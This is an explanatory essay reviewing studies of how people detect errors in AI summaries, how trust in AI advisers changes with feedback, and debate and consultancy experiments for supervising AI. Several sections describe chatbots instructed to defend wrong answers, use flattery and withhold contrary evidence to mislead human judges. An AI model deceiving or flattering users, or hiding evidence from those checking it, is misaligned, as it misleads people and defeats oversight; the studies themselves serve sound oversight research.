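Fox and colleagues did not test human checkers, but they compared their results with those of Biro's physicians, who missed most omissions and missed false statements about as often. This suggests that the large gap between how often the two kinds of error are missed is characteristic of AI judges rather than of checking in general. Fox and colleagues call the comparison "indicative only" because the physicians did a different task with different texts.

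Fox and colleagues list other human detection rates in their appendix. In one study, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4 per cent of omissions, which Fox and colleagues consider an optimistic upper limit. In another, 12 radiologists caught between 42 and 92 per cent of missing words, averaging 61.8 per cent. That task was easier because readers could detect the gaps from the text itself.

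None of these percentages can be used to rank people against machines. The tasks differed in difficulty, and a catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a checker who flags every draft will catch every fault.

Of these studies, only Biro's compares how easily the same people find false statements and omissions in comparable texts, and it used two drafts of each kind. Research on omission neglect gives some reason to expect that omissions are harder to find, especially for readers who know little about the subject. The difference may be smaller for physicians because their training gives them a list of dangerous conditions to look for.

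### What summaries drop or soften

Omitting a few words from a sentence can change its meaning. Suppose a study found that a drug reduced pain in most of the adults who took it for six weeks. A summary that says "the drug reduces pain" omits who took the drug, for how long, and that it did not work for everyone. The study does not support such a general claim, but the sentence looks like an ordinary simplification.

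*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) checked 4,900 summaries from ten models for conclusions broader than those in the source text. One sign was a change from the past tense, which describes what happened in a study, to the present tense, which suggests a general truth. Another was turning a finding into a recommendation.

In one study, several models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of their summaries, even when told to be accurate. Asking them to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse. The odds of a broad generalisation were almost five times as high in AI summaries of medical articles as in summaries by human experts. These models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. But newer models in the study tended to do worse than older ones, so we can't assume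 that the problem will disappear as models improve.

AI summaries can also change the tone of a text. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found that models changed the sentiment of the original text in roughly a quarter of cases. They also had 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of those reviews. People said they would buy the product 84 per cent of the time after reading a summary and 52 per cent of the time after reading the original. They may be more careful when actually spending their own money, but a shopper who reads only the summary can't tell how much milder it is than the review.

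News summaries became milder too. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) examined 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American political articles. The researchers generated the summaries as an ordinary user would, with the built-in features of Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet.

About 28 per cent of left-leaning articles and 33 per cent of right-leaning ones received less slanted summaries, and about 95 per cent of neutral articles received neutral summaries. The browsers also toned down 56 per cent of the articles that expressed anger. This may be an improvement for a reader who wants to know what happened, but Xia and colleagues point out that a journalist's tone can convey how urgent an event is and make the journalist's bias easier to see.

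The browsers made 41 per cent of articles favourable to Republicans more neutral, but only 23 per cent of those critical of Republicans. Xia and colleagues think this difference may come from how journalists express favour and criticism, rather than from political bias in the summarisers. Either way, a reader could not detect the pattern by comparing one summary with its article.

The source article supported 82.8 per cent of the sentences in an average summary and contradicted 2.5 per cent. The remaining 14.7 per cent contained something the article neither confirmed nor ruled out, often true background information. A closer look at 90 summaries suggested that fewer than one sentence in a hundred was made up.

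These figures don't measure omissions, because the researchers had a model split each summary into sentences and check only those sentences against the article.

### Links from summary to source

Checking would be easier if each phrase in a summary linked to the passage it came from. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) built a tool that does this for medical notes. It shows the AI summary beside the note, and when a reader moves the cursor over a claim in the summary, it highlights the matching passage in the note.

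They tested it on 20 people, most of them from a patient and family advisory council. In the first part, each person answered four questions about notes whose GPT-4 summaries contained distortions or unsupported additions, two with the links and two without. People answered 70 per cent of the questions correctly with links (28 of 40), compared with 12.5 per cent without (5 of 40). They were also faster with links, taking 1.8 minutes per question instead of 2.9.

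The researchers chose questions that required readers to notice a disagreement between the summary and the note and to select every correct option out of five, so people would probably make fewer errors in ordinary reading. But the effect is large enough that it's unlikely to be chance, even in a small study. When experts had corrected the summaries beforehand, the advantage was smaller (90 against 75 per cent) and not statistically significant.

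People were not significantly more confident in their answers with links than without them, even though those without links were wrong most of the time. A reader who checks a summary only when they feel unsure would often skip the check when they need it.

Links are well suited to catching distortions because they start from something the summary states. The tenant could select "one month's notice" and see the clause that requires two months. Links should also help readers notice missing qualifications, if they lead to a sentence that includes them. A reader could select "the drug reduces pain" and see the sentence about adults who took it for six weeks.

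But the summary doesn't mention the £600 charge, so the tenant has no phrase to select. Kambhamettu and colleagues' tool offers some help, because holding down a key highlights every passage in the source that the summary covers. The unmarked text is what the summary left out. In a short lease, the clause about the landlord's costs would stand out, but in a long medical record most of the text would be unmarked, and the reader would still have to decide what mattered. The experiment did not test whether people found omissions this way, though two participants came across passages they wanted to understand that the summary didn't address.

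The links can also be wrong, since a model creates them. Experts checked 159 links and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 incorrect. A bad link could make a false claim look well supported to someone who sees the highlight but doesn't read the passage.

People in this study also had a tutorial and questions to answer, which gave them a reason to use the links. When Melumad and Yun gave people AI answers with web links, only about one in four clicked any. More people might highlight a passage on the same screen, since that takes less effort than opening a website, but this would need testing outside the laboratory.

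### Tools that suggest what is missing

Newer tools give the checker a list of possible omissions. *CARE* (2026) marks source sentences that a medical summary may have wrongly left out, as well as claims in the summary that may be false. Three clinicians reviewed summaries with and without these marks, and all three found more true omissions with them. The main measure favoured the tool, because it counted an omission as found if the tool had marked it, even if the clinician had not. But all three also highlighted more true omissions themselves with the marks. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because only three people took part and they worked on test documents.

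A checker could also learn what to expect from earlier examples. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave an AI judge up to five past messages similar to the new one, with the replies clinicians had written. On 100 messages, the judge's labels exactly matched a physician's 50 per cent of the time with these examples and 33 per cent without them. It found 58 per cent of the specific errors the physician had identified, up from 29 per cent. These were errors of all kinds, and only one physician supplied the labels for comparison. Examples also can't show the judge a warning that the earlier clinicians forgot too.

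*OmitEHR* (2026) ranks likely omissions in AI summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians independently reviewed its top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. Both confirmed at least one omission in 24 of the summaries, compared with 12 for a system based on AI judges. This shows that the tool can find real gaps, but not how many it misses or whether a busy doctor would act on its suggestions.

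The clinicians often disagreed about which suggestions were right. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten, but both confirmed only 2.8. Some of this may be carelessness, but an omission is something the reader needed to know, and clinicians can reasonably differ about what that includes. A tool that lists only what both would accept might leave out something one of them considers essential, while a longer list would give both more to read and reject.

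## What people learn from an assistant that is always wrong

People who use an AI every day might learn from its mistakes how far to trust it, but only if they find out about the mistakes. People can see the next day that a weather forecast was wrong, but a tenant may not discover that a summary gave the wrong notice period until she tries to move out. To learn from mistakes like these, people need ground-truth feedback, which is the correct answer from a source independent of the AI.

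Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this feedback matters. In four experiments, people discussed five questions with an adviser that was always right, right half the time or always wrong on the first four questions. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before analysing the data.

### One participant's session

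In the third experiment, a student whose chatbot adviser is always wrong first answers 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rates her confidence in each answer. Intuition is a poor guide to these questions, and students in a trial run got only 47 per cent right. The researchers' software then picks five answers she was very confident about, three right and two wrong.

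One of her wrong answers is that the water level in a swimming pool goes up when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and puts it in the pool. The chatbot, which runs on GPT-4.5, is instructed to defend the wrong answer, so it agrees with her. They exchange messages for up to five minutes. She submits a final answer and then learns that the level goes down. On another question, she correctly believes that a shuffled pack of cards is most likely in an order that has never existed before, and the chatbot argues against her. After four questions, it has supported both of her mistakes and disputed two of her correct answers.

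The fifth question is the one she answered correctly with the most confidence. It might be whether there are more atoms in the universe or more legal arrangements of a chessboard, and she chose atoms. The chatbot tries to persuade her to switch to arrangements. It could make this sound plausible by quoting the number of possible chess games, which is larger than the number of atoms.

Other students in this experiment have a chatbot that is right about the first four questions but defends the wrong answer to the fifth. Each time it persuades a student on the fifth question, it has talked them out of a correct answer.

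### With and without feedback

The third experiment had 420 students, half of whom received feedback after each question. Some had conversations like the one above, while others saw only a one-line hint that labeled an answer correct without giving reasons.

| Share who switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question | After four correct answers from the AI | After four wrong answers from the AI |
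|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students who talked with the always-wrong chatbot became much less likely to follow it. Without feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded slightly more people than the reliable one, but this difference could easily be chance. The margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, because each group had only about 50 people. A good record may therefore make a chatbot a little more persuasive even without feedback, but almost certainly by much less than the 46 points it added with feedback.

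The first two experiments showed the same pattern on questions where people were least sure of their answers. With feedback, the chatbot persuaded 95 per cent of people if it had always been right, 80 per cent if it had been right half the time, and 61 per cent if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, it persuaded about 90 per cent whatever its record. The 61 per cent is striking because an adviser who is always wrong about two-option questions is as useful as one who is always right, provided people choose the other answer.

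The 67 per cent in the third experiment is also a concern. These students had correctly learned that the chatbot was reliable, which made them more likely to give up a correct answer the first time the chatbot was wrong.

### Hints and human advisers

Conversations persuaded 42 per cent of students on the fifth question and hints persuaded 17 per cent, so the chatbot's explanations had a large effect. Similarly, a misleading chatbot planted more false memories than a misleading summary did. The AI's record mattered for hints too, and Jones and colleagues found no significant difference between hints and conversations in how much a good record raised the success rate. People may have learned only whether this source's answers tended to be right or wrong, without coming to trust it as they might trust a person.

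The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, with adults recruited online as participants. Everyone who received advice also received feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83 per cent of the time and the human adviser's 65 per cent of the time. The gap was wider when the adviser disagreed with them on the first question (83 against 50 per cent). On the last question, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90 per cent of people, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55 per cent. For human advisers the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

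The human advisers, however, were other participants who had just tried the same puzzles, not experts. About half the time they had to argue against their own answer. Even when defending a correct answer, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with 5 per cent for the AI. One said that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Someone who hears a bad argument for a correct answer has little reason to trust the adviser more next time. The experiment doesn't show that people would trust a chatbot over a doctor or a solicitor.

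### Why trust started high

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI advisers and lose it, rather than building it up. In the second experiment, where nobody received feedback, the chatbot was about as persuasive on the fourth question as on the first.

The high starting point probably comes more from the explanations than from the AI label. When the AI disagreed with students on the first question of the third experiment, a hint from "the LLM Assistant" persuaded about 30 per cent of those who were due to get feedback, whereas a conversation persuaded between 61 and 74 per cent. People who don't know the subject find it hard to fault a fluent explanation, and without feedback they only get another one with the next question.

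On the first four questions, in conversations without feedback, the chatbot changed the minds of 81 per cent of those who disagreed with it when it was right, and 48 per cent when it was wrong. Yet students who had heard four wrong answers were no less likely to follow the chatbot on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

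Arithmetic also explains why high trust mostly falls. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compares people's beliefs about an AI with a standard formula that treats a first impression as if it came from a number of earlier observations. Suppose a user thinks an AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and gives this belief the weight of ten observations, eight of them correct. One more correct answer raises the estimate to nine out of eleven, or 82 per cent, while a wrong answer lowers it to eight out of eleven, or 73 per cent. So even a perfectly rational user with high trust would react much more to an error than to a success.

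Real users often don't change their stated expectations. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each saw 30 answers from an AI. After each answer, participants learned whether it was correct, then reported how accurate they expected the AI to be. The report didn't change in 67 per cent of cases. Some people may have ignored the evidence, but others may have rounded away a change as small as the two points in the example.

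Feedback can also build trust. In the third experiment, the reliable chatbot persuaded 67 per cent of students who had received feedback on its record, but 38 per cent of those who had not, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The first two experiments better fit the idea that people only lose trust. In those experiments, people were unsure of their answers to the last question, and the AI persuaded about 90 per cent of them even without feedback, so a good record could hardly raise that figure.

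### Confidence, flattery and effort

People who were more confident in their answers were harder to persuade in all four experiments. Confidence also gave arguments for true answers an advantage over arguments for false ones. Jones and colleagues combined the experiments and estimated that the AI was about equally persuasive for true and false answers when people were 50 per cent confident. At 90 per cent confidence, they estimated that it persuaded people about 17 percentage points more often when it argued for a true answer.

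Confidence was a poor sign of knowledge. Of the answers people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence, 45 per cent were wrong. The questions were chosen to trip people up, so the figure would be lower for ordinary subjects. But people also tend to consult an AI about things they are unsure of, where confidence gives them little protection.

The AI was more likely to succeed when it flattered people, for example by praising their logic. When its first message included flattery, its odds of success were about two and a half times as high, after allowing for how the person had opened the conversation. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. Flattery also can't be the main source of the AI's influence, because GPT-5 flattered people in only 8 per cent of comparable conversations, against 40 per cent for GPT-4.5, and was still very persuasive.

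Students in the first three experiments were also scored on need for cognition, their inclination to put effort into thinking. Those who scored higher were harder to persuade, but the effect was small, at about four percentage points for a typical difference between students (one standard deviation). Students who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability gave more accurate first answers but were no better at resisting the AI. Only 3 per cent of these self-ratings were "advanced", so the result is weak evidence about experts.

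### From puzzles to documents

These experiments used short puzzles, and conversations in the first one lasted just over a minute on average. In one respect, the puzzles made false claims easier to catch than in a document, because people could reason their way to the answer. One question was about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. When GPT-4.5 had to argue that the jar was half full on day 5, it gave up in 54 per cent of conversations, since the jar must have been half full on day 9. Reasoning can't expose some false claims about documents, such as a claim that a tenant's lease requires one month's notice when it requires two.

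A tenant can check an AI's answer against the lease, but Jones and colleagues excluded participants who said they had consulted outside sources, so they measured how far people follow an AI when they can't check it. The participants also earned nothing for correct answers and had only five conversations, all in one sitting. People might learn more over months of use, or take more care when a mistake would cost them money.

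The chatbots also had permission to lie and instructions to defend an assigned answer. An ordinary assistant usually doesn't set out to argue for its mistakes, and it is right much more often, which makes an unreliable one harder to identify. The participants could not tell whether their adviser was mistaken or deliberately misleading them. After four wrong answers with feedback, they rated the chance that it had made errors at 5.7 out of 7, and the chance that it had instructions to mislead them at 5.9.

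### What practice with AI writing teaches

Practice seems to make some people very good at recognising AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to judge whether a person or an AI had written each non-fiction article. Four freelancers who rarely or never used AI for writing identified 57 per cent of the AI articles but also labelled about 52 per cent of the human ones as AI, which is little better than guessing. Five others who often used AI to write or edit identified 93 per cent of the AI articles and mislabelled about 4 per cent of the human ones. The majority verdict of these five was wrong on one of 300 articles.

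The results are too good to be luck, though the group had only five people and the researchers had looked for people with a background similar to that of one very successful reader.

The readers explained each decision. They mentioned vocabulary most often (in 53 per cent of explanations), including words that AI often uses, such as "testament" and "crucial". Sentence structure came next (36 per cent), including "not only … but also" and examples that always come in groups of three. Some noticed that every expert in an article spoke in the same style. One looked at names, and 63 per cent of the GPT-4o articles included an Emily or a Sarah. People with little experience relied on worse cues, such as any unusual word or a neutral tone.

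The five experienced readers received no feedback during the study. They probably learned to recognize AI writing at work, where a person who asks an AI for a draft knows who wrote it, so every draft is a correctly labelled example. But the false statements in a draft come with no such label, which is another reason to doubt that experience alone teaches people to check an AI agent's work.

Using AI often may not be enough even to teach people to recognise its style. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), Milička, Marklová and colleagues showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words and asked which one a person had written. Those who received feedback after each pair were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who did not. Frequent AI users did no better than others. Without feedback, people were most often wrong when they felt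 most certain. The passages were much shorter than Russell's articles, and the researchers asked how often people used AI, not whether they wrote with it.

The cues also go out of date. One of the experienced readers found at least 87 per cent of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 17 per cent when a newer model, o1-pro, wrote them. The reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both. When Russell and colleagues told the model which habits to avoid, the reader found none of its articles. Software is catching up with the best readers. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), the current leading models correctly identified the source of both the wording and the ideas in 91 per cent of documents, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-4o.

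A skilled reader or a detector of this kind could have told the tenant that an AI wrote her lease summary, but not that its notice period was wrong, because a false notice period reads just like a correct one. Russell and colleagues didn't investigate the articles' factual accuracy, because their readers seldom used it as a cue. Knowing that a text came from an AI may be a reason to check it, but it doesn't help someone who handles AI text all day decide which statements to check.

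In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had people rate news texts separately on whether a machine had written them and whether they were genuine, since who wrote a story does not determine whether it is true. Participants could not tell whether the author was a person or a machine. But only about 2 per cent of the texts were by people, and the reported totals are inconsistent, because 1,054 participants who each rated at least five texts would have made at least 5,270 judgements, not the 2,318 reported.

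### How people say they adjust their trust

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports an online survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about how they respond to hallucinations, which are false but plausible statements from a language model. Most of the questions were open-ended. Among users, 49 per cent said that hallucinations had not changed their trust in AI, 20 per cent said they trusted it slightly less, and 31 per cent much less. Some of the last group apparently lost their trust during the survey, when they saw an example.

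Thirty-eight per cent of respondents said they always verify what the AI tells them, 51 per cent said they sometimes do, and 11 per cent said they never do. Many decided whether to check based on what was at stake. One person trusted the answers completely when a mistake wouldn't matter, but only 70 to 80 per cent when the answer had to be right. This is a sensible way to decide what to check, but it makes less sense as a belief about accuracy, because an AI doesn't become less accurate when its answer matters more.

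Ryser and colleagues interpret these responses as calibrated trust. But the survey didn't measure how often the AI was right for the respondents, so it can't show whether their trust was well calibrated. Respondents may also have described their own behaviour too favourably. Some who said they always verified the AI's output also said they relied on its summaries without question.

People can sincerely report that they distrust an AI and still find its next explanation convincing. After feedback on four wrong answers, participants in Jones's first experiment rated their likelihood of following the adviser in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7, even though it had just persuaded 61 per cent of them on the last question.

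The people in the survey may still be right about when they check. They were describing situations in which they could look things up and had something to lose, and the experiments included neither. Records of what people do after receiving an AI's answer would be better evidence than either study.

Users can also find out whether an answer is correct by checking it themselves. But several respondents said they check only answers that seem strange or wrong. Nearly all the errors they find this way will be implausible ones, so they could come to think that AI errors are easy to spot. To find out how often plausible answers are wrong, they would have to check some that look fine.

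## Questioning an AI about a text the reader cannot see

Someone who asks an AI about a document they have not read depends on it for the facts, whereas the people who discussed puzzles with a chatbot could at least try to work out the answers themselves. Researchers have tested whether asking questions can make up for not having read the text. In their experiments, a judge has to answer a question about a long text with the help of advisers who have read it, some of whom are defending a wrong answer. The judge questions the advisers to find out whether they are telling the truth, rather than to understand a passage, as the school pupils did with their chatbot.

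Most of the experiments use *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The people who wrote and checked the questions read the whole passage first. Other people, under tight time limits, could answer only half of the questions, so skimming is often not enough. The experiments with judges mostly use hard questions about old science-fiction stories, and offer the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer.

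### One adviser and a spy story

In consultancy, the judge questions a single adviser, the consultant. The researchers have the consultant argue for the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, without telling the judge which. A judge who always agrees or always disagrees with the consultant therefore scores 50 per cent. To do better, the judge has to weigh the consultant's arguments and ask questions to work out when the consultant is right.

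*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) includes a consultancy about a story called "The Cool War". In the story, a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cuban agents. The judge had to say why. The correct answer is that Pashkov wants a scapegoat for his own plans, but the human consultant had to argue that Pashkov wants the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

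The consultant quoted what Pashkov tells the Cubans: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge was not satisfied and asked what a dishonest adviser would cite for the scapegoat answer. The consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest but said that argument would be hard to make convincing. The judge then asked for a summary, the first and last lines of the story, and evidence of Pashkov's intentions. After the consultant's eleven speeches, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60 per cent confidence, saying that evidence might be hidden.

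The judge was right about that. During the sale, Pashkov pockets an invoice from the Cubans' table, and he later leaves it in a stolen car to frame them. The consultant copied out the line about pocketing the invoice but never mentioned the car. Asking what happened to the invoice might have exposed the plan, but the invoice looked like a passing detail in a long extract about ammunition and cigars.

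### Written arguments that did not help

In the first two experiments, judges could not ask questions but could look at the passage for a short time. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for either the correct or the wrong answer, with supporting quotations. They then gave the judges, 194 online workers, 90 seconds per question. Some judges had only the passage, some also had the quotations for both answers, and some had the passage, the quotations and the arguments.

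Accuracy was 63 to 70 per cent with the passage alone, 72 to 74 per cent with quotations, and 68 to 72 per cent with quotations and arguments, depending on the type of question. The quotations helped, but adding arguments to them did not. In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, nearly a quarter said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them.

Perhaps each side needed a chance to answer the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers added counter-arguments. The 16 best of 32 judges had up to five minutes for each judgement and could decline to answer. They chose the correct answer 74.8 per cent of the time with the passage and quotations, and 72.2 per cent of the time when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, but the difference was not statistically significant.

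### Human debaters and consultants

Michael and colleagues changed several things at once. Judges could not open the passage, but they could question the advisers for as many rounds as they liked. Continuing slightly lowered their score. Some sessions were consultancies, and others were debates in which two advisers defended opposite answers. Advisers could quote the passage, and the software highlighted exact quotations so that judges knew they were genuine.

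The 19 participants took turns as judges and advisers. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, and six were members of the research team. In some sessions, GPT-4 replaced the human advisers.

| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| Debate between AIs | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
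| Consultancy with an AI | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

Judges scored well above 50 per cent in consultancies, but they were more accurate in human debates and needed fewer rounds. The ten-point gap in accuracy is only just significant (p = .04). The participants had more practice with debates, because the researchers introduced consultancy four months into the experiment. That may have widened the gap.

Human consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. GPT-4 was so bad at deceiving judges that they were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87 per cent) than when it defended the correct one (74 per cent). Judges could spot its clumsy lies but had no equally clear sign when a consultant was honest. Newer models are probably much better at defending a false answer. In Jones and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5, arguing for the truth gave the AI less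 of an advantage than it gave human advisers.

### AI debaters with verified quotations

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stronger AI advisers. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the software kept the one that a second copy of the model, acting as a reader, rated most persuasive. Another program compared every quotation with the story and marked it as verified only if the words matched exactly. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

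Twenty-one judges, selected from 30 candidates, made 953 judgements on 47 questions. Accuracy was 88 per cent with debates and 78 per cent with consultancies. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 per cent of the time, which is better than chance, so the wording alone must have contained some clues. That figure comes from a separate set of 24 questions, which may have been easier or harder than the other 47.

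Letting judges ask their own questions made surprisingly little difference to their accuracy. Judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who read a finished debate. In consultancies, accuracy did not differ significantly between judges who asked the questions themselves and those who had GPT-4-Turbo ask them. But every consultancy included questions, so the experiment does not show how accurate judges would have been with the consultant's arguments alone. In a test with AI judges, accuracy in consultancies rose with the number of rounds, which is some evidence that questions help.

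Quotations seem to matter more than arguments. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 81 per cent said they relied mostly on quotations. Khan and colleagues also tested AI judges with quotations alone, arguments alone, or both. These AI judges did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone, because free text made it easier for advisers defending wrong answers to mislead them. The 2022 workers had also benefited from quotations but not from arguments.

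Khan and colleagues warn that their results apply only where advisers can provide verified evidence. Without such evidence, an adviser defending the wrong answer could invent a different plot, and a judge who has not read the story could not tell.

### Weaker results without a hidden text

Newer experiments have asked people to judge real-world facts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges were right about controversial factual claims 70.1 per cent of the time after a debate. They again did better after debate than after consultancy.

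*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reported weaker results. The researchers recruited 507 people and chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments, and it had no source text to quote that was hidden from the judges.

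Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In the consultancy group, accuracy did not really change (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after), but people became more confident in their answers, so consultancy did more harm than good in this experiment.

The debate group started below 50 per cent, so more than half of its 16-point gain only brought it up to the score expected from guessing. The percentages imply that this group had about 92 people, which gives its final score a margin of error of ten points either way. The nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance.

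Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps judges more when it gives them information they lack than when it has to change a belief they already hold. Few people already hold a belief about a fictional spy's motives. They also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

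### What a follow-up question can do

Another of Michael and colleagues' consultancies shows how well questioning can work. In the story "Muck Man", doctors turn people into "changelings" by altering their bodies to suit other planets. The judge had to name the main benefit of becoming one. The correct answer was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences, but the consultant had to argue that it was superhuman powers.

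The judge first asked the consultant whether changelings become more adaptable or whether becoming a changeling is how people adapt to a planet. The consultant committed to the second definition, which made it harder to present the change as a general gain in power.

The judge also noticed that the consultant had quoted a phrase about the "advantages of changeling bodies" but not what came after it. Because each quotation showed its position in the story, the judge could ask for the missing words by number. The consultant supplied some of them and skipped others, but the judge kept asking until the consultant had to reveal that "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". The judge chose the correct answer with 90 per cent confidence.

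A commitment is useful because the judge can compare it with later statements. If an AI adviser says that a tenant can leave with one month's notice and later mentions two months' rent after notice, the tenant can ask how both can be true. But a false story can be consistent, so the judge also needs a verified quotation to compare it with. If the tenant asks for the exact words of the notice clause, the AI has to either quote the sentence that requires two months' notice or fail to produce a quotation that can be verified.

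Participants in Michael and colleagues' feedback sessions worked out which requests were hardest to dodge. When a judge asks for evidence for the other answer, a dishonest consultant can simply say there is none. This is harder to do when the judge asks for evidence against the other answer. It also helped judges to ask for the text on either side of a quotation, because advisers often stop quoting just before a sentence that weakens their case.

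A verified quotation proves only that the words are in the text. For example, Pashkov does tell the Cubans that he favours disturbances near the United States, but that is not why he sells them weapons.

### Evidence that nobody mentions

Evidence is hardest to uncover when the consultant has left it out and the judge has no reason to suspect it exists. Michael and colleagues found this problem in 52 per cent of the human consultancies that judges got wrong, and Khan and colleagues in 74 per cent of theirs. Asking directly does not solve it, because a dishonest consultant may say there is no contrary evidence, just as an honest one may when there is none. If both always give this reply, the judge learns nothing from it.

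The participants also recommended that the judge ask for random parts of the story. But a consultant could quote at most 500 characters per round, about 1.8 per cent of the average story's 27,700. If one sentence decides the question, a passage chosen at random has roughly a 2 per cent chance of containing it.

Asking more questions also helps less than you would expect from simple arithmetic. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses conversations as a series of checks, using estimates of how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries it out wrongly. Suppose each question lets a false answer through 70 per cent of the time. If the questions were independent, only 17 per cent of false answers would get through five. But if every question fails for the same reason, because the consultant never mentions the stolen car, five questions may catch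 few more false answers than one.

An opposing adviser helps the judge a great deal because the judge no longer has to think of the right question. In a debate about "The Cool War", the opponent quoted a report that the Cubans blamed "a fat little Russian" for framing them, and later quoted the sentence in which Pashkov leaves the invoice in the stolen car. After three rounds, the judge was 99 per cent sure of the correct answer.

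A debate also lets the judge learn from what goes unchallenged, because a claim is more likely to be true if a well-informed opponent has every reason to attack it and does not. This may be why judges in debates needed fewer quotations than judges in consultancies.

The judge may still not see important evidence if the opponent overlooks it. In 46 per cent of the human debates that judges got wrong, the adviser defending the correct answer failed to use important evidence. Khan and colleagues found poor use of evidence in 67 per cent of the wrong judgements after AI debates. Judges can also end a debate too early to benefit from the opponent. In a quarter of the errors in human debates, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other.

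### Questioning an ordinary assistant

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. Usually no opponent is there to mention what the AI left out. But unlike the consultant, an ordinary assistant has no assigned side and is right far more than half the time.

Suspicion can make a reader less accurate when the AI is usually right. In the human consultancies, judges were right 60 per cent of the time when the consultant was defending a wrong answer. They were right 74 per cent of the time overall, so if half the consultants were honest, judges were right about 88 per cent of the time with those. Suppose a reader with the same success rates questions an AI that is right 95 times in 100. The reader would accept about 84 of the correct answers and reject three of the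 five wrong ones, and so would be right 87 times, compared with 95 for a reader who accepted every answer.

By this calculation, questioning an AI and then judging its answer by impression does more harm than good once the AI is right more than about 83 per cent of the time. Real readers would probably be less suspicious than the judges, who knew that half the consultants were misleading them. But the calculation shows why a reader should not reject an answer merely because the AI defended it badly. Readers can better use questions to find the passage that shows whether the answer is right.

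An assistant that is not trying to win may also give contrary evidence when asked, as GPT-4 sometimes did even when it had a side to defend. But Jones and colleagues suggest that models may be more persuasive when they argue for positions they already favour. If so, a mistaken AI could be harder to catch than one instructed to defend a falsehood. It may also leave out a clause that it has misread as irrelevant, and repeat the misreading whenever the reader asks.

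Experiments on open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend, are closer to everyday use. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used this design to test simple ways of keeping human participants from accepting the adviser's answer too readily.

The other difference is that everyday readers can often open the source. Opening it removes the main weakness of consultancy, but most of Melumad and Yun's participants did not open their sources. The 2022 experiments most closely match the situation of a reader who has the document but little time. Readers in those experiments did better when somebody had picked out relevant passages for them, and arguments gave no further improvement. A tenant with the lease open would therefore do better to ask the AI where the lease mentions payments, and read those clauses, than to ask it to defend its summary.

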